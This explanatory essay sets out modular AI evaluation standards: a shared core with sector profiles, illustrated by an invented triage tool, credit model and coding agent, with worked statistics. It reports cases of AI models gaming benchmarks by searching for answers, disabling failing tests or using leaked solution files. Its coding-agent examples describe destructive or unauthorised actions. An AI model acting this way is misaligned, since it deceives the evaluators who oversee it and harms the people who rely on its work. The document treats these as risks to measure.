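# Modular AI evaluation standards: a shared core with sector-specific extensions

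## What a shared core and a sector profile are

A modular standard for evaluating AI has two layers. The core is a single document that sets out what applies to every AI system. Each sector profile is a separate document that adapts the core to one field. Standards bodies have long used this arrangement in computer networking and cybersecurity, and researchers now propose it for AI. It is an open question whether one core can serve medicine, finance and software engineering, which differ in what counts as harm and how much of it is tolerable.

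### Technical standards and who writes them

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The interested parties agree on it by consensus and a recognised body approves it. This definition comes from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, applies it to AI in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). NIST also publishes voluntary guidelines, which it distinguishes from standards in the strict sense in *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026).

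Companies mostly adopt standards voluntarily too, although a law or a contract can make one compulsory. The choice of verb then matters a great deal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission.

Committees write standards, and their members come from companies, governments, universities and civil society. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) distinguishes five levels of standard-setting: international, regional, national, industry and corporate. Industry standards often contain the more detailed technical specifications. Much of the international work on AI takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work at the request of the European Commission. If the Commission has cited a standard in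 the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can claim a presumption that it meets the matching legal requirement. The US government has less control because it is one participant among many in private-sector committees.

SC 42 writes mostly horizontal standards, which apply across sectors. A sectoral (or vertical) standard serves a single sector, such as healthcare or transport. NIST expects that sectors will often need their own practices, clarifications and adjustments before they can use a horizontal standard, and it wants horizontal standards to keep that extra work small. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a horizontal standard cannot set a pass mark that makes sense everywhere, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. It can still require risk management, documentation and robustness tests, and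 it can name the properties to measure for a broad class of systems, such as classifiers.

### Three imagined systems

Three invented systems make the differences between sectors concrete.

The triage tool reads the symptoms and vital signs of patients who arrive at an emergency department and flags those who need a doctor at once. If it fails to flag a patient with a heart attack, that patient may die waiting. If it flags too many people, everyone else waits longer. Clinicians measure these two errors with sensitivity, the share of urgent patients whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of non-urgent patients whom it does not flag. The number of errors also depends on how many patients are urgent. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the tool will on average miss two or three patients and wrongly flag 190 if 50 of 1,000 are urgent. If 200 are urgent, it will on average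 miss ten and wrongly flag 160.

The credit model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default, and a lender uses the estimate to approve, refuse or price the loan. Bad estimates can harm creditworthy applicants whom the lender turns away and borrowers who take on debts they cannot repay, and they can also lose the lender money. A single default does not mean the model has failed, since some borrowers with a 5% risk will default. Failure can be seen only across many loans, when 12% of the borrowers in the "5%" band default, or when the lender approves one group of applicants far less often than another without any difference in repayment to explain it.

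The coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software with little step-by-step direction. An engineer asks it to fix a bug, and it reads the code, edits it, runs commands and reports back. Its failures are actions, such as deleting a customer database, using a password without authorisation, or delivering code that passes every test but contains a security hole. These failures harm the company that runs the agent and the users of the software, who may never learn that an agent wrote it. Test cases are also harder to choose for the agent. An evaluator can sample from past patients and past loans for the first two systems, but somebody has to design the agent's tasks and decide which commands count as violations.

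### How a profile changes a core

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI and a well-known candidate for a core. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the framework's four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under "map", it records what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Under "measure", it assesses the mapped risks quantitatively or qualitatively. Under "manage", it uses those results to monitor and respond to the risks. Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories of desired outcomes. NIST is now revising the framework, in part because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate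 change.

The subcategory Measure 2.6 shows how a core can leave room for a sector. It calls for evidence that a system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed "the risk tolerance", but gives no figure for that tolerance. The missing figure is a hook, a gap that the writers of a core leave on purpose for a profile to fill. Bisconti and Galisai, who use the word in this sense, want horizontal standards to define families of tests and leave hooks for the targets.

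NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) defines a use-case profile as an implementation of the framework for a specific setting or application, and gives hiring and fair housing as examples. A sector profile is broader than one organisation's plan. In its training slides, NIST contrasts a single bank's use of facial recognition to enrol customers with a profile for financial lending as a whole. NIST also allows for cross-sectoral profiles, which cover a technology or business process that many sectors share, such as large language models. The coding agent would fall under a cross-sectoral profile as well as any profile for software engineering.

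A profile can adapt a core in four ways, the first of which is to select among its options. For example, the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ranks the framework's subcategories by their priority for the operator of a system. An operator who monitors a finished triage tool would rank them differently from the engineers who trained it.

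Sector profiles can tighten a requirement in the core. Where the core requires regular evaluation, a clinical profile might require it every month. Filling a hook also tightens the core, because an empty hook imposes no restriction. Bisconti and Galisai sketch a clinical profile of this kind. It uses the core's tests and requires a triage system to maintain a minimum sensitivity and specificity across a stated range of prevalence (the share of patients who are urgent). The system's confidence estimates must also stay calibrated in each of several demographic groups, so that in every group, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk are urgent. A rail profile could use the same tests with entirely different limits.

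An extension adds a requirement, test or category that the core lacks. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes extensions to OSCAL, a machine-readable format for describing security controls. An OSCAL entry holds an identifier, a description and a list of properties. The proposed profile adds 16 properties for AI, including the severity of a control, the metric that an evaluator should compute and the justification for the threshold.

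And a sector profile can specify what the core's terms mean in its sector. Under Measure 2.6, a system should also be able to "fail safely". For the triage tool, this could mean handing the patient to a nurse, for the credit model, passing the application to a human underwriter, and for the coding agent, stopping before it changes live software.

When a profile only tightens, adds to or faithfully interprets the core, every system that satisfies the profile also satisfies the core. Selection can remove that guarantee. If the hospital profile drops one half of the core and the bank profile drops the other half, two products can each conform to a profile and have no requirement in common. The NIST framework carries this risk because it lets users pick among its categories and prescribes no template for profiles. Profiles can also be layered on other profiles. In December 2026 NIST (2026) released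 a revised draft of a cybersecurity profile for semiconductor manufacturing, and one of the main changes refined its relationship to an existing profile for manufacturing in general.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a future standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), distinguishes between these four terms, though much writing on AI treats "testing" and "evaluation" as the same thing.

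Evaluation is any documented way of determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, using numerical or qualitative evidence. Verification is an evaluation of whether a system meets its specification, while validation is an evaluation of whether it meets the needs of a particular use. Testing is one of several methods of evaluation. A test measures one or more characteristics through a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Examples include scoring a system's answers on a fixed dataset and flooding it with queries to see how it handles the load.

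Suppose a hospital orders the triage tool and specifies a sensitivity of 95% on 10,000 past records. The developer tests the tool on those records and uses the result to verify that it meets the specification. The hospital then tries the tool on the night shift, where nurses enter fewer vital signs than the old records contain. The tool begins to miss urgent cases, so it fails validation even though it passed verification. Interviews with the nurses would also be part of the evaluation, though they are not a test.

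NIST points out that validation requires the evaluator to know the use, the context and the organisation's needs, while verification does not require the same insight into the user. A core can therefore describe how to plan a validation, but someone who knows the hospital has to supply its content. NIST also warns about measuring the wrong object. An organisation that defines a system's security as the security of its model will overlook the infrastructure around it. For the coding agent, that would be a serious omission, because much of the danger lies in the passwords and machines that the agent can reach.

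### Process, method and threshold

A standard can specify an organisation's processes, a test method or a pass threshold, and many disputes about common standards arise because people have different kinds of standard in mind.

A management-system standard covers an organisation's processes, such as who is responsible, how risks are recorded and when they are reviewed. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known one for AI. A supplier could comply with it and still sell a poor triage tool, because it sets no level of accuracy for the product. A test-method standard specifies how to measure a property. For example, ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance metrics for classification and related tasks. A threshold is the result that counts as a pass. The table applies these distinctions to the three imagined systems, using invented figures.

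| | Triage tool | Credit model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Review risks after every change to the model | Review risks after every change to the model | Review risks after every change to the model |
| Method | Measure sensitivity on records that doctors have labelled | Divide the approval rate of each group by that of the most-approved group | Run 1,000 set tasks in an isolated environment and count unauthorised actions |
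| Threshold | At least 95% | At least 0.80 | None |

The process is the same in every column, but the methods differ, though the first two could come from one family of statistical tests. A threshold means little without its method. For example, "95% sensitivity" depends on which patients are included and who decides which of them were urgent. Even the agent's "none" depends on the number of runs. Seeing none in 1,000 independent runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

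Standards bodies have made the most progress on process standards. NIST considers process-oriented frameworks especially important while the metrics needed for performance-based standards are missing. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, repeats NIST's observation that relatively few SC 42 projects have focused on measurement. More such projects are now under way, including a series on AI testing.

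A standard can share a method and keep thresholds local. *Position* (2026) proposes a common machine-readable record of risk evidence and leaves thresholds and enforcement to each jurisdiction. Its sample record stores the lowest ratio of selection rates between age groups (0.82) and the threshold (0.80) in separate fields, so a regulator with a stricter limit could reuse the ratio and replace the threshold. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* would also require whoever sets a threshold to name its source. One of its examples is the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. Anyone who used that figure in a lending profile would have to explain why a threshold from hiring suits loans.

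### Three positions

Bisconti and Galisai favour a common core with sector profiles. Horizontal standards would set the processes, families of methods and forms of evidence, and each profile would add its field's metrics and thresholds. Under the approach NIST's outline points towards, evaluators in every sector would share terms, a procedure for planning an evaluation and rules for documenting it, but would choose their own tests. On the sector-led view, each field's regulators and professional bodies write AI into the rules they already apply, much as the US bank regulator OCC (2026) has told its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

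## The case for a common core with sector profiles

AI is usually one part of a larger system that includes other software, human operators and an organisation's procedures. Bisconti and Galisai base their case for a layered standard on this point. Their example is a model that estimates how likely a piece of equipment is to fail. The estimate can do harm mainly through how maintenance staff respond to it, since they may reschedule inspections around its warnings or stop trusting it after too many false alarms. People who write a standard for all AI systems cannot foresee these circumstances, so they cannot decide how many errors are acceptable.

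Bisconti and Galisai also limit what sectors can change, writing that "sectoral standards cannot redefine the fundamentals" of managing and testing AI risk. Some of those fundamentals are statistical. A triage tool's miss rate and a coding agent's rate of unauthorised actions are both proportions that an evaluator estimates from a sample, and the same formula gives the uncertainty of both estimates.

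The proposed core would contain duties, test methods and rules for evidence. A provider would have to declare what the system is for, analyse its hazards, and trace every hazard to a control and every control to a test. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so an evaluator would first measure the system with fixed software versions and fixed random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), then vary the conditions in a controlled way and record how much the results change. The evidence would go into a portfolio with a common index, a table linking each document to the legal provision it supports, and a log of changes after release. A hospital supplier and a bank could both follow these rules as written.

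*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar division for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It combines a common trustworthiness scale, from T0 to T5, with a profile for each domain. Each profile would set the safety thresholds, the scenarios that evaluators must test and the conditions for downgrading or suspending a system.

### Robustness as a test case

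The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not say how to measure robustness. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask what a standard would have to add. A system is robust, roughly, if its performance stays similar when its inputs change a little. An evaluator cannot test that until someone decides which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes. Tamponi and colleagues call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" and argue that the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

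Two published studies tested medical image classifiers built as convolutional neural networks, a common design for recognising images. One classifier detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes to an image calculated to mislead the model. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States to see whether it would work on a different population. Both teams used the same measure of how well the classifier separates diseased from healthy cases, and compared its value before and after the attack or change of population.

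This fits the layered model well, since a core could hold the before-and-after comparison and a profile could specify the disturbance. But both systems classify medical images, and a medical profile that prescribed only adversarial attacks or only a change of population would omit a test that one of them needs. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want each domain to have a catalogue of possible disturbances, sorted by use, data and model, together with a repository of recommended practices that standards bodies maintain and providers can add to. Such a profile would guide the choice of tests without fixing a single list, so two medical products could still undergo quite different tests.

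Sector standards could drift apart. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this need not happen if each sector's standard is "built on" the horizontal ones, but they have no working set of layered AI standards to check this against. Sectors could still diverge if "built on" allows profiles to drop parts of the core. The core's writers would therefore need a rule that profiles may add to or tighten its requirements but not weaken them, much as ISO/IEC 27009 governs sector versions of an information-security standard.

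European institutions have not fully settled how much they want from the common core and how much from sector profiles. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in a report cited by Tamponi and colleagues, asks for a small number of horizontal requirements and for sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal requirements to be prescriptive enough to guide the choice of tests for a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies leaves more room for profiles, because it allows specifications for particular domains and asks for at least a range of technical options where a standard cannot cover every use.

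### What supporters expect to gain

A shared vocabulary would let a regulator, a supplier and a buyer read the same report in the same way. At present they may not agree on basic words. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that people's understanding of "harm", "data" and "AI system" can vary between fields such as finance and healthcare.

Bisconti and Galisai also expect laboratories to reuse their tools and expertise. A program that computes confidence bounds works the same way on data about patients as on data about borrowers. Singapore has already built something similar for applications based on large language models. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They cover five risks across all sectors: inaccuracy,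 biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to malicious prompts. IMDA is gradually adding the recommended tests to Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit.

The kit also shows the limits of reuse. IMDA can recommend ready-made tests for undesirable content, such as the AILuminate benchmark. It recommends no common benchmark for biased decisions or data leakage, because both depend too much on what the application does and what data it can reach. For bias, it offers methods instead. In parity testing, an evaluator compares outcomes across groups. In perturbation testing, the evaluator changes one attribute of a case, such as the applicant's sex, and checks whether the decision changes. A lender and a hospital could share the procedure and the software, but each would need its own test cases and definition of fairness.

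With a common core, suppliers that sell in several sectors could document their risk process once, and every assessor would know where in the portfolio to find it. Bisconti and Galisai expect a common structure to make third-party assessments faster and more consistent, though they do not measure the saving.

The last expected gain is that assessors could move between fields. Kim and colleagues tested part of this idea. They wrote one set of interview questions and one grading scheme, which rates each stage of a system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They applied both to a large private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for helping to allocate housing assistance, and found problems in each case. The firm had built its tool largely because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically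 feasible. At the agency, an end-user could not find out how the model affected the people it was meant to help.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. Kim and colleagues revised the questions between the two trials and did not collect data on how well either system performed, so their result supports shared questions about process more than shared tests of performance. Of the six experts they interviewed, one repeatedly called the framework too high-level, and three suggested that a domain-specific process could make companies more willing to take part.

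The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a larger exercise that concentrated on technical testing. In 2025 the foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. The pilot shows that outside firms can test systems in many sectors, but it is weaker evidence that a firm that has tested a bank's chatbot could assess a hospital's triage tool equally well.

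Assessors would also need more training under a layered standard, because they would have to understand both the core and the profile. Bisconti and Galisai want each sector's authorities to train and cooperate with the digital technology authorities. Otherwise, each authority may assume the other has checked a control that neither has checked.

### An invented core and three profiles

The three systems from the start can show how the layers would work. The standard below is invented, and so are its thresholds. Its core has four clauses:

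1. Define each failure before testing. Count failures in independent trials and report a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Compare the bound, not the observed rate, with the limit in the profile.
2. If the system outputs probabilities, compare them with what actually happened and report 95% confidence intervals.
3. Repeat the measurements with disturbed inputs and report both sets of results.
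4. Record the version of the system, the test environment, the number of trials and any cases left out.

The upper bound in the first clause is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results. If the true rate were higher, a result as good as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time.

In the triage profile, a failure is an urgent patient whom the tool does not flag. The profile sets a minimum sensitivity of 95%, so the upper bound on the miss rate must not exceed 5%. Suppose two suppliers both report a sensitivity of 97%. The first supplier's tool missed 30 of 1,000 urgent patients, so its upper bound is about 4% and it passes. The second supplier's tool missed six of 200, so its upper bound is about 5.8% and it fails. The larger test is expensive because, if 5% of arrivals are urgent, it requires about 20,000 patient records. A real profile would also set a minimum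 specificity, because a tool that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%.

The credit profile requires calibration in each group of applicants. The whole confidence interval for a group's default rate must lie within three percentage points of the predicted rate. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for 2,300 borrowers and 219 of them (9.5%) default. The model looks well calibrated overall. But 2,000 of the borrowers belong to group A, where 204 default (10.2%), and 300 belong to group B, where 15 default (5%). The interval for group B runs from about 3% to 8%, so the model fails. It overstates the risk of lending to group B, but the error barely shows in the overall rate because group A is so much larger. A lender that relied on the model would overcharge or turn away people in group B who would probably have repaid.

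Under the coding profile, a run fails if the agent takes a destructive action, such as deleting data that its task did not cover. At most 1% of runs may fail. A good agent may have no failures during a test, so the evaluator has to work out whether that result is enough to show that the agent meets the limit.

If an agent takes a destructive action in a share *p* of its runs, the probability that it takes none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

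Statisticians call this the rule of three. A cap of 1% requires about 300 clean runs, and a cap of 0.1% requires about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number for 1% as 299, calculated for tests of harmful model outputs.

The rule long predates AI agents. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety specialists, following regulatory guidance, apply it to side effects that did not appear in trials. Its use in both fields is good evidence for a shared method, because the formula is the same whatever the failure is.

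A single failure makes the test longer. If the agent destroys data once, the evaluator needs about 475 runs in total, with no second incident, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the evaluation of control policies that learn by trial and error, notes that the number of runs grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It recommends adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. The core would need a rule for when to stop, because a supplier that checks the bound after every run and stops as soon as it passes gets many chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

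The test will also reject many agents that meet the cap. An agent that takes a destructive action in 0.5% of its runs, half the rate the profile allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 clean runs. A supplier that wants a good chance of passing must either build an agent far safer than the cap requires or pay for a longer test. The profile's writers therefore have to consider the cost of testing when they set the cap.

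The runs also have to be independent and realistic. Repeating ten easy tasks 300 times reveals little about how an agent would handle other tasks. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that configure computer networks and found no damage to services already running on the network, whichever interface the agent used. However, their pilot had at most 20 runs for each interface, and even 20 clean runs leave an upper bound of about 14% on the rate of damage. They attribute the clean record to the network, which kept customers' services isolated from one another. The coding profile therefore has to specify the test environment as well as the cap, or a supplier could pass by testing its agent where it has no opportunity to cause damage.

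This method does not work for very rare harms. Kaur compares a given harm rate with one half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot shift the odds between the two by a factor of two. A profile with a cap that low would have to rely on other evidence, such as proof that the agent cannot access the data it might destroy.

The table shows what the three profiles share and where they differ.

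| Clause | Same in every profile | Triage tool | Credit model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Compare the 95% upper bound with the limit | Urgent patient not flagged: at most 5% | Applicant scored without income data: at most 1% | Destructive action: at most 1% of runs |
| Calibration | Compare predicted and actual frequencies | Within five points overall | Within three points in each group | Does not apply |
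| Disturbed inputs | Measure again and report both results | Missing vital signs | Loans from a recession | Failing tools, misleading files |
| Record | Version, environment, trials, omitted cases | No change | No change | No change |

The core has the same wording for all three systems, but it suits some better than others. A single default does not mean the credit model failed, so the credit profile has to count something else as a failure, such as scoring an applicant without income data, which is a much less serious error than missing a heart attack. The calibration clause does not apply to the coding agent, which outputs no probabilities, but the clause is conditional so that the coding profile does not have to drop it.

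### The objection that such a core is empty

Without a sector profile, a supplier could comply with all four clauses and still sell a triage tool that misses half of all urgent patients, as long as the supplier reported the misses correctly.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-2, on how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) predict that this standard will mainly support procedural compliance. Suppliers would still decide which errors matter most, how to weigh them, which data to test on and what result is good enough, and enforcement agencies would judge those decisions later. Tamponi and colleagues likewise warn that purely horizontal (cross-sector) rules on robustness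 may turn out "operationally meaningless" and encourage superficial compliance.

Neither group wants to solve the problem by putting thresholds into the core. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across so many uses. The dispute is therefore about how much a core can achieve without thresholds.

A common core can achieve a fair amount because its rules on methods and evidence restrict what a supplier can claim. The second triage supplier could not advertise a sensitivity of 97% without also reporting that the true miss rate might be almost 6%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population. If the core required sensitivity and specificity as separate figures,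 the supplier of such a program would have to report a sensitivity of zero, which would show that the program was useless even without an agreed threshold.

These rules would also change common practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading research conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A company preparing for an official safety assessment may take more care than researchers publishing a benchmark, but the figure suggests that a simple requirement to report confidence bounds would be new to many people who design AI tests.

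Honest reporting, however, restricts what a supplier can say about a product but does not keep a bad product off the market. That requires someone to set the limits that the core leaves to sector profiles, and it is not certain that anyone will. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards bodies typically avoid hard questions of value, and they do not expect either of two more specific technical reports now on the way, on computer vision and on language tasks, to settle which risks are acceptable. A committee that will not choose an acceptable miss rate for all of AI may be just as reluctant to choose one for medicine.

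Medicine may be too broad a category for a single performance threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a skin cancer system should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-up of high-risk patients. Lower performance may be enough if the system only supplements visits to a general practitioner. A useful profile would then have to cover one use within medicine, which would increase the number of profiles and the work of writing them.

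Bisconti and Galisai suggest that when nobody yet knows the right threshold, the core could require a staged release, in which the supplier exposes the system to more people step by step and monitors it for early signs of harm. A hospital might run the triage tool alongside its nurses for several months, without acting on the tool's advice, and count the patients that the tool and the nurses each missed. That would produce the data for a sensible threshold. Someone would still have to decide when the results were good enough, and IMDA's guidelines leave that decision to each organisation.

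## The case for standardising methods and reports but not tests

A committee that cannot agree on a pass mark for every AI system may also disagree on which tests to use. Much of NIST's recent guidance avoids this problem by letting evaluators choose the tests and mainly covering how they plan and report their work.

### NIST's outline for a testing standard

NIST's 2025 outline is the plan for a "zero draft", a text that the agency prepares with public input and offers to a standards committee as a starting point. The finished standard would apply to every sector and type of AI system. Its first three clauses would set the scope, list related ISO documents and define terms such as testing and validation. Clause 4 would explain the requirements and limits of each kind of evaluation and what evaluators should document. Clause 5 would cover the organisation responsible for the evaluation, including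 how it turns an objective into something measurable, consults interested parties and keeps its assessors independent.

Specific methods would appear mainly in two appendices, one of worked examples and one cataloguing current techniques. NIST explains that the field is changing too fast for a standard to prescribe methods. It also acknowledges that supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, already has well-established ones. The triage tool and the credit model would probably use supervised learning, so the argument that the field is changing too fast is weaker for them than for the coding agent.

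NIST gives another reason not to standardise tests, which applies however fast AI changes. An evaluator can measure user satisfaction with narrow metrics that a program computes, or by surveying users. Narrow metrics tend to give more repeatable results but can leave out part of what matters. Surveys can capture more but are less precise and cost more. A standard that prescribed one of the two would impose the same trade-off on every organisation, whatever it needed to know.

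The outline is stricter about reports. NIST wants them to be more detailed than in other fields, because results for AI systems are often probabilities that readers can easily misunderstand. Evaluators would state what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are, how far the results generalise and how they might change over time. They would also justify their choices, such as prioritising one objective over another. For example, a supplier that reported 97% sensitivity for its triage tool would have to add that all the test records came from day shifts.

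The outline is still far from being a standard. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, NIST would have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

NIST set up the project partly to speed up standard-setting, but progress has been slow. It asked for comments on the outline for the testing standard by September 2025, and still listed the standard as a draft outline at the end of July 2026. A companion text on documenting models and datasets reached a full public draft that month. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards, describes the team in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as still turning the outlines and feedback into concrete text.

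### A procedure for building custom assessments

While that work continues, organisations can already try a separate NIST draft guideline, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", each of which relates to a concept the organisation wants to measure. In *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

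A hospital might apply the four stages to the triage tool as follows. The details are invented.

1. Articulate and organise. The hospital decides what it wants to find out, which is whether the tool would get urgent patients to a doctor sooner without making everyone else wait much longer.
2. Define and construct. It chooses three blocks: urgent patients missed, nurses' responses to the tool's flags, and waiting times. It then plans two events, a replay of last year's records and two weeks of supervised use, and two tools, a software log and a questionnaire for nurses.
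3. Apply and measure. Staff run both events and collect the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. The hospital combines the results and asks what they support. Suppose the tool missed few patients in the old records, but nurses on the night shift ignored half of its flags. The hospital would then need to find out why before it relied on the tool, however good the sensitivity looked.

A bank could apply the same stages to its credit model and choose entirely different events, tools and blocks. Someone who knew the method could follow both reports, but the reports might share no measurements.

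In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) sees this flexibility as a strength. Marks advises companies on governance, risk and compliance, and has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. The NIST draft warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people target it. A developer that trains its system for a known benchmark may raise the score without improving performance in real use. Marks wants buyers to ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what they left untested.

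That argument rests on professional experience rather than a comparison of custom and standard tests. A custom procedure can become a formality too, since a company could fill in a form for each of the four stages without learning anything.

The framework also starts from the organisation's objectives, which may conflict with other people's interests. A lender, for example, may mainly want to reduce its losses. The four stages would help it measure that well, but applicants it wrongly refuses would have no say in what it measures. NIST lists reducing negative impacts among the purposes of testing, and its outline for a standard calls for input from interested parties. But the lender controls the procedure, so applicants have no remedy within it if the lender consults them and then ignores them. A regulator or a sector profile would have to require the test that the lender left out.

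### Good practice for one kind of test

A standard can also describe how to run a particular kind of test well without choosing the questions. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft of this sort, AI 800-2, for language models and the agents built on them. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers tests that software runs and scores automatically. It has one section on setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, another on running the evaluation and a third on analysing and reporting the results.

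According to the news site Executive Gov, NIST's draft describes automated benchmarks as best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less effective for tasks that are subjective or involve people. Such a benchmark would suit many of the coding agent's bug fixes but not a nurse's response to an alert.

NIST invited developers and others to comment on the draft until the end of March 2026 but does not plan to publish their responses. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell which practices companies supported and which they resisted.

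Government evaluators from nine countries and the EU have since built on the draft. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for outside firms that run existing benchmarks. It advises them to decide why they are testing, define the construct (the property they want to measure) and only then look for a benchmark. The order matters because evaluators who start with a convenient benchmark may measure whatever that benchmark covers instead of the property they meant to measure.

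To make results comparable, the network advises evaluators to always score outputs in the same way, with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on what they want to learn. They should keep the prompt fixed to find out how well it works across several models, but may need to adapt it to find out what each model is capable of, since a model can do badly because the instructions did not suit it.

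Adapting prompts also carries a risk, because an evaluator who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to the test questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning and about 20–30% for the final score. This is difficult with small benchmarks. A benchmark with 40 questions leaves about ten for the final score, and a model that answers five of the ten correctly could have a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 81%, at 95% confidence. The network says the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages.

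The scoring rule can change a result even more than the prompt. One common rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose the coding agent fixes a certain kind of bug in 30% of its attempts. The chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the agent scores about 83% under pass@5. The 30% figure is more useful to an engineer who will let the agent try once, and the 83% figure is more useful to one who can check five attempts and keep the one that works. A report that gave either figure without the scoring rule would mislead one of these engineers.

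Evaluators should also keep full logs, because a score alone may conceal cheating. The network lists models that searched for the answers online, disabled a test they were failing or found a solution file left in the test environment. In each case the software could record a success even though the model had not solved the task. If another AI model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements.

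This advice would be useful in many sectors, but it mainly concerns tests of what language models can do, so it excludes the credit model and any triage tool not built on a language model. The network also leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and it refers evaluators of agents to other guidance for the problems specific to agents. For both reasons, the advice does not cover the chance that the coding agent will delete a customer database.

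NIST is extending its guidance to other kinds of test. In November 2026 it released a draft on uplift studies for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with their existing tools, such as an internet search. The same design would suit the triage tool, since a hospital wants to know whether its nurses recognise more of the urgent patients with the tool than without it. Common guidance is thus becoming modular too, but by type of test rather than by sector.

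### A reporting standard written for one domain

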